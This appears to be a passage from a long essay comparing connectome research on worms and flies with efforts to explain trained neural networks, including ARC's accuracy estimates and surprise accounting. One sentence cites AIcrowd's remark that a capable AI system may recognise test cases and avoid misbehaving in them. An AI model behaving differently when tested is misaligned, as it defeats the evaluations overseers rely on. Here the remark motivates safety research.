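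Slow and fast effects are difficult to separate. Suppose a neuron's activity depends on its last value with strength 0.5 and on the value before that with strength 0.3. Comparing only consecutive moments would give a single effect of about 0.71, because the last value also carries information about the one before it. Kinger and colleagues separate the two effects by including every moment in between. The connections they found matched the connectome better than those from existing methods, so ordinary activity carries some information about the wiring. But no recording included every neuron, and an unrecorded neuron that drives two others can still make them look connected.

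### Using a task instead of recordings

Creamer and colleagues filled in the missing numbers from recordings of the worm's brain. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model of the fruit fly's circuit to detect motion, without using any recordings to build it. They knew what the circuit was for from decades of research on how flies detect motion.

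A fly's eye is a hexagonal grid of nearly identical units, and the column of neurons behind each unit varies little across the grid. Lappalainen and colleagues assembled the wiring for 64 types of neuron from several partial maps and repeated it across 721 columns, which gave a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

The connectome reduced the model's unknowns from well over a million connection strengths to 734 numbers. All neurons of a type shared a resting voltage and a time constant, which sets how quickly the neuron reacts. The other roughly 600 unknowns were the strength of a single synapse from each type to each type it contacts. Ten synapses between two cells were therefore exactly twice as strong as five between another two cells of the same types. Data on neurotransmitters and receptors determined whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

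The researchers showed the network video sequences and adjusted the 734 numbers until a second artificial network could determine from the first network's activity which way each part of the image was moving. To keep the second network from learning to detect motion by itself, they gave it only the activity at a single moment. Motion is a change over time, so the comparison of earlier and later images had to take place in the fly's circuit.

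They trained 50 such models, which ended up with different settings, and compared the simulated neurons in the ten that did the task best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly's eye respond mainly when light increases and others when it decreases. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 types of neuron. The typical prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion and that the neurons feeding into them do not.

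Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how much of this came from the wiring and how much from the training. When they kept the full connectome but set the unknown numbers at random, the models still predicted well which neurons prefer light and which prefer dark, but did badly on the direction of motion. Models trained with only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells, predicted poorly. Some properties of these neurons therefore follow from the wiring almost regardless of the unknown numbers, but motion detection needs both the cell-by-cell wiring and training on the task.

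This approach depends on knowing the task. Detecting motion is a well-defined problem with a measurable right answer, and the circuit is among the best-studied in neuroscience. It is much less clear what to train a model to do for the interconnected neurons in the worm's head that take part in many behaviours at once. The 26 studies had also all appeared before the model, so its predictions about neurons that nobody has measured are a more demanding test. Lappalainen and colleagues suggest, for instance, that neurons called TmY3 detect motion by a route separate from T4 and T5.

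### How many neurons must one record?

The 50 fly models had the same wiring and did the same task, but with different settings. Similarly, Prinz, Bucher and Marder's simulated crab circuits had produced the same rhythm in hundreds of thousands of ways. If the same wiring can work with so many settings, a researcher might have to record nearly every neuron to find the right ones, and the connectome would then save little work.

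Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, found that adding recordings from a small number of neurons to a wiring diagram can be enough to predict the activity of the rest. They used two artificial networks. The "teacher" stands in for a real brain. The "student" has the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons, such as gain, which determines how strongly a neuron responds to its input. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also matched the rest.

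In a toy network, two neurons excite each other, and at every step each neuron's new value is the other's previous value multiplied by its own unknown gain. Both start at 1. With gains of 0.5 and 0.8 the activity dies away, and with gains of 2 and 1.5 it grows without limit, so we can't tell from the wiring alone even whether the network will fall silent.

Suppose two neurons are wired only to each other, and each one's activity is its gain times the other's previous activity. Both start at 1, and we record only the first, which reads 1, then 0.5, then 0.4. Since the second neuron started at 1, the first neuron's gain is 0.5. The next reading, 0.4, is 0.5 times the second neuron's previous value, so that value was 0.8. Since the first neuron also started at 1, the second neuron's gain is 0.8, and we can calculate everything it will do without recording it. This depends on knowing the wiring.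 If the first neuron might instead have been exciting itself, or receiving input from a third, many other explanations would fit the same three readings.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's experiments included teacher networks built from two of the fly's circuits. After training on a few recorded neurons, the student network predicted the activity of unrecorded ones well above chance, while students without the connectome failed. The number of neurons to record depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent patterns it takes to describe what the whole network does, not on the size of the network. A thousand neurons that always rise and fall together in a few combinations may need no more recordings than a hundred that do the same. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most informative to record.

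If this carries over to real brains, it is very good news for anyone hoping to use the connectome of a large one. However, the student has a considerable advantage over a neuroscientist, because its wiring is exactly the teacher's and no signals in the teacher travel outside that wiring. Real connectomes contain errors, and real neurons release neuropeptides, which carry signals outside the wiring. The best sign that the idea holds despite these complications is that Creamer and colleagues' model could also predict the activity of withheld worm neurons from the activity of the others.

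### A worm's brain in a fly's body

All of these researchers judged their models by what individual neurons did. The walking fly with a worm's connectome for a brain was a warning against judging by the animal's behaviour, which is more tempting because anyone can see whether a simulated fly walks. *The digital sphinx* (2026) describes how Brunton, Abe and colleagues built that fly.

The simulated body has 148 sensors for the positions and movements of its trunk and legs. Brunton and colleagues fed these signals at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or smell. The separately trained network turned the worm's output into leg movements by controlling 42 actuators. It learned by trial and error to copy the recorded movements of real flies.

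*The digital sphinx* claims that a randomly connected network could have replaced the connectome but does not test this, as reviewers noted in the reports eLife published with the paper. One asked for a control in which the connectome was shuffled or replaced with a random network, which Creamer and colleagues did run. The omission matters because walking and a worm's crawling are both rhythmic. Two reviewers thought the worm's circuits might be contributing a real rhythm, which the trained network then adapted to six legs. One of them suspected that the same result would be harder to get with a less repetitive behaviour, such as finding one's way by sight.

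The same reviewer asked how anyone would have known the model was meaningless if it had not been so obviously absurd. If the researchers had used a fly's connectome and connected the right sensors to the right neurons, the fly would have walked just as well, and no one could have told from its walk whether the connectome contributed to it.

Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model holds up much better to that question. The network that read the model's activity could not detect motion on its own, the predictions got worse when they removed detail from the wiring, and they checked neurons as well as the final output. Anyone who claims to have explained a language model can be asked for the same kinds of control.

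### How a worm turns towards a smell

None of this work explains a behaviour from beginning to end. Creamer and colleagues' model predicts how a signal spreads through the head of a worm that is held still. Because the model is linear, activating a neuron in it always has the same effect, whatever the rest of the brain is doing. A study of how worms follow smells found that a moving worm's brain does not work so simply.

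A worm that is heading the wrong way backs up for a few seconds, bends its head sharply and sets off in a new direction. In *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Kramer, Wan and colleagues (2026) filmed worms crawling towards butanone, which they like, or away from octanol, which they avoid. The turns put the worms on a better course more often than random turns would, although biologists had generally assumed that the new direction was random.

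As a check, the researchers paired each worm's heading before a turn with the angle of another turn from the same film. These shuffled turns improved the heading less often than the real ones. Worms that were further off course also made larger turns. A worm lies on its side, so it can turn only towards its back or its belly, and it chose the better direction slightly more often than chance would predict. This small preference means the worm has some information about where the smell is before it turns.

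Several types of neuron in the head were candidates for steering it because they come in two versions, one connected more to the muscles on the back side and one more to those on the belly side. Kramer and colleagues recorded brain activity in 32 freely moving worms as they encountered octanol, and identified about 102 neurons in each. During every turn, certain neurons became active in a set order. Some responded to where the smell was, the activity of others predicted the direction of the coming turn, and others drove the movement.

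The recordings also showed that the activity of some neurons depends on whether the worm is moving forward or backward. The activity of neurons called SAA tracks the swings of the head, and it fluctuates much more when the worm is backing up. Another type, RMDD, is active during head bends to one side when the worm moves forward and to the other side when it moves backward.

Kramer and colleagues then interfered with particular cells to find out what each contributes. The neurons in the sequence bias the angle of the coming turn, end the reversal and carry out the turn. The sequence also depends on tyramine, a monoamine that Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* describes as the worm's counterpart of adrenaline. Without it, a worm may get stuck in reverse or fail to turn, even though it still has the neurons that end reversals and carry out turns.

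## What did the worm teach about larger brains?

Biologists have confirmed several discoveries from the worm in mammals, and the clearest concern single molecules. The discoveries of the genes *unc-13* and *unc-6*, for example, began with mutant worms that moved badly ("unc" is short for "uncoordinated") and did not come from the wiring diagram.

### Two genes that carried over

Neurons store neurotransmitter in packets called vesicles and release it when a vesicle fuses with the cell's outer membrane. Worms need the gene *unc-13* for normal release. The protein it encodes shares parts with proteins that respond to calcium and other signals inside cells. *Mammalian Homologues of Caenorhabditis elegans unc-13 Gene Define Novel Family* explains that this resemblance suggested a role in controlling release, so researchers looked for related genes in rats.

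Mouse neurons also need their versions of the worm protein UNC-13 to release neurotransmitter. Augustin, Rosenmund and colleagues (1999), in *Munc13-1 is essential for fusion competence of glutamatergic synoptic vesicles*, studied neurons from mice that lacked one version, Munc13-1. The excitatory synapses looked normal under an electron microscope, but most released nothing when the neuron fired, because their vesicles never became ready to fuse. A few excitatory synapses and all the inhibitory ones still worked. Varoqueaux, Sigler and colleagues (2002), in *Total arrest of spontaneous and evoked synaptic transmission but normal synaptogenesis*, traced these exceptions to another version, Munc13-2. Neurons without either version released no neurotransmitter at all. Deleting these proteins abolishes or greatly reduces release at every synapse researchers have tested in mice, flies and worms,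 according to *Munc13 supports fusogenicity of non-docked vesicles at synapses with disrupted active zones*.

The silent mouse neurons still formed the normal number of synapses, and the synapses looked normal. A connectome of these neurons would look healthy, even though no neurotransmitter would cross its synapses.

The worm gene *unc-6* helps guide axons, the long fibres that neurons grow to reach other cells. *Role of Netrin-1 Signaling in Nerve Regeneration* recounts that biologists reported in 1990 that axons in *unc-6* mutants go astray on their way up or down the body wall, and that they cloned the gene in 1992. Other biologists were looking for a substance that draws certain axons towards the floor plate, a strip of cells along the underside of a vertebrate embryo's spinal cord. Serafini, Kennedy and colleagues (1994), in *The netrins define a family of axon outgrowth-promoting proteins*,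 purified two such proteins from chick embryo brains and found from the gene sequences that both were related to the worm protein UNC-6. The vertebrate researchers would therefore have found netrins without the worm, but the match showed that very different animals use the same kind of signal. *A Subtle Network Mediating Axon Guidance* reports that mice with no netrin-1 also have severe defects in axon guidance.

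Netrin's role in guiding axons has held up better than the explanation of how it works. Biologists used to think that netrin spreads out from its source and that axons follow its rising or falling concentration. But Yamauchi, Yamazaki and colleagues (2017) found in *Netrin-1 Derived from the Ventricular Zone, but not the Floor Plate* that axons in the hindbrain rely on netrin from a different source, the zone lining the brain's inner cavity.

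*Short- and long-range roles of UNC-6/Netrin* (Hooper, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in worms by editing the gene so that UNC-6 should stay attached to the cells that make it. In the edited worms, axons growing towards the back set off correctly, with 84% of the finger-like protrusions at their tips on the correct side, compared with 82% in normal worms. Beyond the midline, only 48% were on the correct side, compared with 70% in normal worms. Contact near the source therefore seems to set the direction, and UNC-6 that spreads further helps to maintain it. When the researchers made otherwise normal worms produce extra UNC-6 in the wrong places, these axons still grew the right way, which should not have happened if they were following differences in its concentration.

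### Slicing larger brains

Researchers still map larger brains by slicing and photographing them, as White's group did with the worm, but they no longer do most of the tracing by hand. For the fly brain, Dorkenwald and colleagues used software to trace the neurons and detect the synapses, then had people correct the tracing. Fly laboratories started by correcting the neurons they cared about, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge corrected most of the rest with help from volunteers.

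Dorkenwald and colleagues also used the map much as Chalfie had used the worm's. They traced connections from light sensors in the fly's simple eyes to the neurons that carry commands to the body, and used the pattern of excitation and inhibition along the way to suggest how the circuit might work.

In 1979 Francis Crick called it impossible to map the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and record the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to doing both in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched film clips and moving patterns, then cut the same piece of brain into 27,972 slices over 12 days. Five automated microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices and produced two petabytes of images. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells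 and half a billion synapses.

Mapping the block of mouse brain took only three or four times as many slices as White's group had prints of the worm, but each slice covered roughly a square millimetre of densely packed fibres. The map is also incomplete. People have checked only some of the neurons, and some fibres lead to cells outside the block.

Worm researchers had to match recordings to connectomes from other worms. Here, the activity and the wiring came from the same animal, so researchers could compare them directly. They found that excitatory neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other, and that this holds across layers and several visual areas.

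### Predicting what a fly neuron sees

Most successful explanations of circuits from their wiring have come after researchers already knew what the circuits did. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, tried to predict function from wiring instead. Researchers had sorted the 40,000 neurons in each of the fly's optic lobes into types, but had recorded the visual responses of fewer than 20% of the types. Seung chose a group called Dm3, whose function was unknown.

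Each point on the hexagonal grid of the fly's eye has its own Tm1 neuron, which responds to light at about that point. A Dm3 cell spreads over many points but typically receives strong input from only three Tm1 cells, which lie in a straight line. If the Dm3 cell simply adds up its inputs, it should respond best to a dark line at that angle. The inputs to the three types of Dm3 cell line up, on average, with the three main axes of the grid. Seung therefore predicted that these cells detect the orientation of lines and edges, as part of a circuit for recognising shapes. Three other types that Seung included in the circuit should respond best to lines roughly at right angles to those.

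When Seung published these predictions in October 2024, nobody had reported recording a Dm3 cell's response to anything the fly saw, and he left testing them to physiologists. The predictions relied on earlier recordings of what Tm1 cells respond to, as well as on the wiring. Seung also had to presume, from images and gene activity, which cells excite and which inhibit.

### What should not carry over

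Every worm has the same named neurons, so researchers can combine measurements from many animals. Randi and colleagues needed to do this to build their atlas of signals. In the fly, researchers usually have to match types of neuron instead of individual neurons. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares two fly connectomes and finds 3,166 types that can be reliably identified in both. The strong connections between types were mostly the same, but the number of synapses in a connection varied by a surprising amount. The most common type in a region for learning and memory was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. In the mouse cortex, too, researchers can match neurons across animals only by type.

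Most worm neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage, while neurons in mammals rely heavily on spikes that last about a millisecond. Slow recordings can capture much of what happens in a worm but would blur a mammal's spikes together.

Neuropeptides may reach a much smaller share of a larger brain. The worm's nervous system is at most about 50 micrometres thick, so a peptide released on one side does not have far to go. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a peptide takes about 100 times as long to spread ten times as far. Larger brains use neuropeptides too, but a map linking every cell that makes a peptide to every cell that can detect it would probably include many connections too long to work.

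### Should neuroscientists finish the worm first?

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Baker and colleagues argue that neuroscientists should learn to simulate the worm's complete nervous system before attempting a larger one. They want to measure how each neuron responds to any combination of inputs, including chemical signals that bypass synapses. These responses can change with the worm's internal state.

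To measure these rules, Haspel and colleagues propose engineering worms in which a few random neurons, about two per worm on average, respond to light. An experimenter could then shine light on the whole animal and record every neuron, without aiming at a particular cell. There are about 90,000 ways to pair 302 neurons, and they estimate that one automated microscope could handle 50,000 worms a year. They calculate that the project needs about 900,000 seconds of recording, such as 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. This is 250 hours, which the proposal mistakenly gives as 250 days. In their simulation of a 100-neuron network, longer recordings improved the predictions somewhat, but stimulating neurons during the recording improved them far more.

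They would count the project as a success if, for example, 1,000 simulated worms responded to any stimulation as 1,000 real ones do, with the same variation between individuals. The simulated worms should crawl, feed, lay eggs and choose between behaviours, but the project leaves out learning because it takes too long to test at this scale.

The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* makes a similar case but emphasizes molecules more. It proposes recording a worm's neurons while stimulating them, then mapping the wiring and molecules in the same animal, and repeating this in many worms. Researchers could use the results to model how a neuron's molecules determine its responses. They might test the model by removing the same ion channel from it and from a real worm, then comparing the two.

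According to both proposals, this knowledge should help with larger brains. Haspel and colleagues concede that measuring the input-output function of a human cortical neuron by stimulation seems infeasible, because such a neuron has around 10,000 inputs. They hope instead to learn from the worm how to predict a neuron's effects from a connectome labelled with molecules, and then to apply this to labelled connectomes of larger brains. The Transmitter's essay predicts that studying the worm will yield general principles, which researchers would then test in other species.

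The strongest objection is that rules learned from the worm may be wrong for neurons that spike and have thousands of inputs, and the experiments that could reveal this are infeasible in a human brain. Haspel and colleagues suggest checking the rules in organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. That would test the rules on human cells, but not on a whole brain.

Some researchers would rather start with the fly. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose stimulating neurons with randomly flickering lasers and measuring how other neurons respond. Because the experimenter controls the flicker, a hidden neuron that drives both the stimulated and the measured neuron cannot make them look connected when they aren't. Only around 0.01% of the fly's roughly 10 billion pairs of neurons share a synapse, so the method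 starts by assuming that the neurons in the other pairs have little direct effect on each other. In simulations, this assumption cut the data needed at least tenfold.

However, the simulated fly's connection strengths were a distorted version of the connectome, so the test favoured a method that relies on the connectome. Connection strengths in a real brain might not resemble the connectome as closely. The worm neuron RID, for example, strongly affects other cells through neuropeptides. Enough data would correct the resulting error, but using the connectome would then reduce the amount of data needed by less. A mouse has about a million times as many possible pairs of neurons as a fly, and no complete connectome to narrow them down.

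### Did any of the wiring carry over?

So far, molecules and methods have carried over from the worm more readily than its wiring diagram. Part of the reason is that worms and mammals inherited *unc-13* and *unc-6* from a common ancestor, and the genes have stayed similar enough to recognise. Biologists could search for relatives of a worm gene in a rat, but until 2024 they had no complete wiring diagram of another adult animal in which to search for a worm circuit. The lack of matching circuits is therefore weaker evidence against the wiring diagram's relevance to larger brains than it seems.

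This also limits what we can learn from the genes about artificial networks. Engineers build toy transformers and frontier models from the same kinds of parts, such as attention heads, so researchers already know the parts are shared. They still need to know whether training arranges those parts into similar circuits, and research on the worm offers little evidence about whether circuits carry over from small networks to larger ones.

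Hobert's remark that the worm's wiring revealed principles common to much of biology would be a counterexample, but the Scientific American article does not specify those principles. The crab's stomach circuit is a better counterexample. According to The Transmitter's essay, it showed how circuits keep their activity stable, and the same principle held in mammals. This principle concerns how a circuit behaves, so it is neither a molecule nor a laboratory method. But researchers learned it from a circuit whose activity they could record, not from a wiring diagram alone.

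Seung found another possible counterexample in the fly. Dm3 cells mainly inhibit cells that prefer other orientations, while the cells they connect to mostly excite others of their own type. Neuroscientists had proposed both patterns for the mammalian visual cortex more than 40 years earlier. If recordings confirm that these fly cells detect orientation, two very different brains may use similar wiring for the same task, although the idea came first from research on the larger brain.

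## If every weight is known, what is left to explain?

Much of the difficulty in understanding the nervous system of the worm C. elegans comes from missing data. Researchers had to guess which synapses excite and how strongly, and for decades they had no map of the worm's neuropeptides. They don't have these problems with artificial networks, yet most artificial networks remain unexplained.

### The worm and the transformer side by side

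| | Worm | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and strength of a connection | Researchers infer them from gene activity or recordings | Exact numbers in the weights |
| Signals outside the map | Neuropeptides and monoamines | None |
| Activity | Noisy recordings of some of the neurons | Every activation, for any input |
| Removing a part | Kill a cell or breed a mutant | Set any weight or activation to zero, then restore it |
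| Individuals | Wiring varies from worm to worm | Copies are identical |

Missing measurements therefore can't be why a transformer remains unexplained, but nobody can record its response to every possible input. Even the adder with 57 weights accepts 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a computer trying a billion pairs a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Knowing how the adder treats every pair requires reasoning from the weights.

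Attention complicates that reasoning because it changes the network's effective connections from one input to the next. Training fixes what a head copies, but the network recomputes the attention proportions *A*(*i*, *j*) for every input. If a head gives a word 0.9 of its attention in one sentence and 0.05 in another, the effective connection is 18 times stronger in the first sentence, even though the weights are the same. Similarly, when a unit in an MLP layer has a value of zero, its outgoing connections contribute nothing for that input.

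Neuromodulators similarly change the effective wiring of the crab's stomach circuit by silencing some connections and restoring others. A transformer's effective wiring changes with its input, but its weights also contain the rule for these changes, and anyone can record the result. The changes make a transformer harder to summarise, but they don't leave anything unmeasured.

### A microprocessor with a perfect wiring diagram

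In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) suggested that better tools might eventually make interpreting data, rather than obtaining it, the hard part of neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested that scenario on a computer chip.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. A team called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of real chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip.

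The researchers first analyzed the chip's wiring. They used a program that sorts neurons into types by their connections, and it found several types of transistor in one part of the chip, including a group that stores the chip's state. Physically, the chip has only one type of transistor.

They then disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped just one game. The remaining 1,565 made no difference. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to conclude from these results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors.

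Recordings were misleading in a similar way. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as neurons in the visual system respond most strongly to certain images. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they displayed were not directly related to brightness. As in real brains, pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but larger groups were far from independent. The average activity of a region showed rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

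To find out which regions of the chip influence which others, the researchers used Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another's future. It correctly showed that the registers, which hold the numbers in use, affect the accumulator, where results build up. In the game Pitfall, it missed the influence in the other direction. Finally, the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them does little to explain how the chip processes information.

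None of the analyses recovered the hierarchy of levels that an engineer uses to describe the chip. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a unit that adds them. That unit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. An engineer who knows that an adder turns two bits into a sum and a carry can ignore its transistors when thinking about the level above.

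The obvious objection is that brains differ from processors. Jonas and Kording agree that brains work more slowly, do far more in parallel and have neurons with far more inputs than a transistor. But they argue that the chip should be the easier case because it has fewer kinds of part and no randomness. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a method could fail on the chip for reasons that don't apply to an animal. Killing neurons one type at a time did help Chalfie's group find the worm's touch circuit.

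The choice of behaviour probably matters more. Chalfie's group studied a reflex with only a few steps, whereas starting a game uses much of the chip. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, and that someone who suspected it contained adders could have looked for them. A working neuroscientist would have followed up the first results with that sort of guess. The study is therefore good evidence that standard analyses alone don't produce an explanation, but weaker evidence that a patient experimenter would fail.

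It also leaves open whether a neural network can be explained the way an engineer explains a chip. People designed the chip in levels, but training doesn't have to organize a network that way. A standard for explaining trained networks should therefore not assume that they divide into neat modules.

### Estimating accuracy without running the network

ARC treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A mechanistic estimate is a prediction of the network's performance deduced from its weights rather than from running it on sample inputs. In January 2026, ARC applied this standard to the tiny networks in AlgZoo, where it mostly uses accuracy, a closely related measure, instead of loss.

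Such an estimate can be very poor. If a network has to pick one of ten positions, anyone can guess that it will be right 10% of the time without looking at a single weight. ARC therefore compares estimates with random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. If the true accuracy is *p*, the expected squared error after *N* samples is

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*.

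If a network is right 95.3% of the time, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 samples gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate matches sampling if it is at least this accurate for the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to its weights or retraining it from different starting points.

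In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center made this comparison the focus of its research. Its conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that given suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic method always does at least as well as sampling. The advice might include a record of how training arrived at the weights.

Such a method would be useful in practice because sampling is bad at finding rare failures. If a network fails once in a million inputs, 10,000 samples will show no failure about 99% of the time. AIcrowd, which ran a 2026 contest with ARC, adds that a capable AI system may recognise obvious test cases and avoid misbehaving in them.

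### Counting surprise

Matching sampling doesn't mean that an explanation is complete. For that ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much of the network's behaviour still looks like coincidence. An outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so correctly calling one coin flip carries one bit and calling ten in a row carries ten. The rule is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

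The explanation itself is surprising if it relies on many facts about the network that could have been different, so someone can't "explain" a network with a long list of special cases.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the rule with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit takes eight true-or-false inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin flip, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

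Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs. Recording this takes one bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits, bringing the total to about 107.

The circuit has two halves. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, and the NOT gates are arranged so that the halves always give opposite answers. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR always gives TRUE. This explanation leaves no surprise and takes 23 bits, one for each of the seven pairs of gates, the 15 pairs of inputs and the final OR.

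For ARC, an explanation is complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation used to select the network. If training in effect picked out one network in 2⁴⁰, the limit is 40 bits. An explanation with much more surprise than this has probably missed a pattern. The explanation need not be elegant. A lookup table is good enough if the network has memorised facts and no shorter explanation exists.

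ARC does not require an explanation to be a proof. A proof has to allow for the worst effect of every interaction between a network's parts, including interactions that don't contribute to the network's success, and in a large network these allowances would outweigh the result. ARC reached this conclusion after supporting work on compact proofs about a small transformer. In its explanations, ARC assumes that no pattern exists unless someone has pointed one out, as people do when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros. Someone who finds a new pattern can overturn such an explanation.

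### The network with ten weights

ARC's analysis of a trained network led to the two-unit network with hand-set weights of +1 and −1. When the inputs are 1 and then 2, the units end at 1 and 0, so the scores are 1 and −1 and the network picks the first position. When the inputs are 2 and then 1, the units end at 0 and 1, so the scores are −1 and 1 and it picks the second.

The trained network also has ten weights but gives a wrong answer about once in 13,000 times. To see why, ARC rescaled the network's units, without changing its output, so that the input weights became +1 and −1. The remaining weights had the same signs as in the hand-built network but different sizes.

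Suppose the first number, *a*, is positive. After the second number, *b*, the first unit receives *b* − *pa* and the second receives *ra* − *b*, where *p* = *r* = 1 in the hand-built network, and *p* ≤ 1 and *r* ≥ 1 in the trained one. Let *D* be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. *D* equals −α times the first unit plus β times the second, where α and β are positive numbers set by the output weights. The network is right if *D* is negative when *b* is larger and positive when *a* is larger.

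If *b* is greater than *ra*, only the first unit is active, and *D* = −α(*b* − *pa*) is negative, as it should be. If *b* is less than *pa*, only the second unit is active, and *D* = β(*ra* − *b*) is positive, which is also right. Mistakes can happen only when *b* lies between *pa* and *ra*, close to *a*. Both units are then active, and

*D* = (α*p* + β*r*)*a* − (α + β)*b*.

The network gets these close cases right if the numbers multiplying *a* and *b* are equal. They can be equal even if *p* and *r* differ noticeably from 1. For instance, with *p* = 0.9, *r* = 1.1 and α = β, the two inaccuracies cancel and both numbers are 2α. In the trained network, the two numbers agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). A negative *a* leads to three similar cases, so there are six in all.

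The error rate follows from geometry. Picture each pair of inputs as a point on a plane. The network should change its answer along the line *b* = *a*, but it changes along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. At 45 degrees, that difference in slope turns the line by half as much, 1/4,096 of a radian. One sliver of wrong answers lies on the positive side and another on the negative side, so together they cover 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction on the plane equally likely. The error rate is therefore the slivers' share of a full circle:

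1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000.

This estimate is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network. It took a handful of calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match its accuracy.

ARC counts the surprise as follows.

| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between the units is larger or smaller than 1 | 4 |
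| Which multiplier is larger in each of the four cases with one active unit | 4 |
| Near-equality of the multipliers in the two close cases, 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | about 40 |

Rescaling and algebra add no surprise because they would work for any weights. The explanation also predicts the error rate almost exactly, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, which probably had to bring the multipliers this close together.

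That last step is a judgement, since ARC did not measure the optimisation. The count also depends on how carefully someone counts. In the algebra above, ARC had already counted the sizes of *p*, *r* and their counterparts for negative *a*. The four comparisons between multipliers follow from those sizes, so 36 bits would be enough. Four bits hardly matter here, but in a larger network nobody would know how many such savings they had missed.

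### From 32 weights to 432

Checking every case works when there are only six. Each unit can be on or off after each number, and each combination of these states gives the network a different effective wiring, with its own simple formula. A network with *d* units that reads *n* numbers has at most 2^(*dn*) combinations. That is 16 for the smallest network, 4,096 for the one with 32 weights and about 10⁴⁸ for the one with 432. Many of these never occur, but the number still grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A list of them would soon contain more bits than the weights, and working through it would take far longer than sampling.

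The 32-weight network has four units, reads three numbers and finds the second-largest 98.5% of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in it and used them to reduce the number of separate calculations. This gave two estimates of the network's accuracy that roughly matched the efficiency of sampling, though one needed more computation than the other. ARC is less sure than before that its understanding is complete, but it learned enough to build a network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

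The 432-weight network has 16 units, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for features in it and found some simple ones. Units 2 and 4, for example, keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 is set to the sum of the two units' previous values, and unit 4 is set to the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. If the sequence starts 3, 7, 5, the units hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 7 and 0, so their sum is 3, then 7, then 7 again.

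Unit 7 uses this sum to calculate how far the latest number is below the largest. In the sequence 3, 7, 5, the result is 2 after the 5 arrives. Units 1 and 6 make similar comparisons but leave out one earlier number. This is useful for the task because when the largest number is left out, the largest one remaining is the second-largest overall. In the example, leaving out the 7 gives 5, while leaving out the 3 or the 5 still gives 7. ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-unit network that is right 99% of the time.

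These descriptions cover five of the 16 units. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so they can't be separated into small groups in the same way. ARC also could not match most of the trained units to units in its hand-built network, so the hand-built network may solve the problem differently. Even the five descriptions are approximate, and the errors grow as the units get more complicated. The figure of 95.3% can't be derived from this account. ARC would regard an estimate that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough, and has challenged other researchers to find one.

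### Attempts on the challenge

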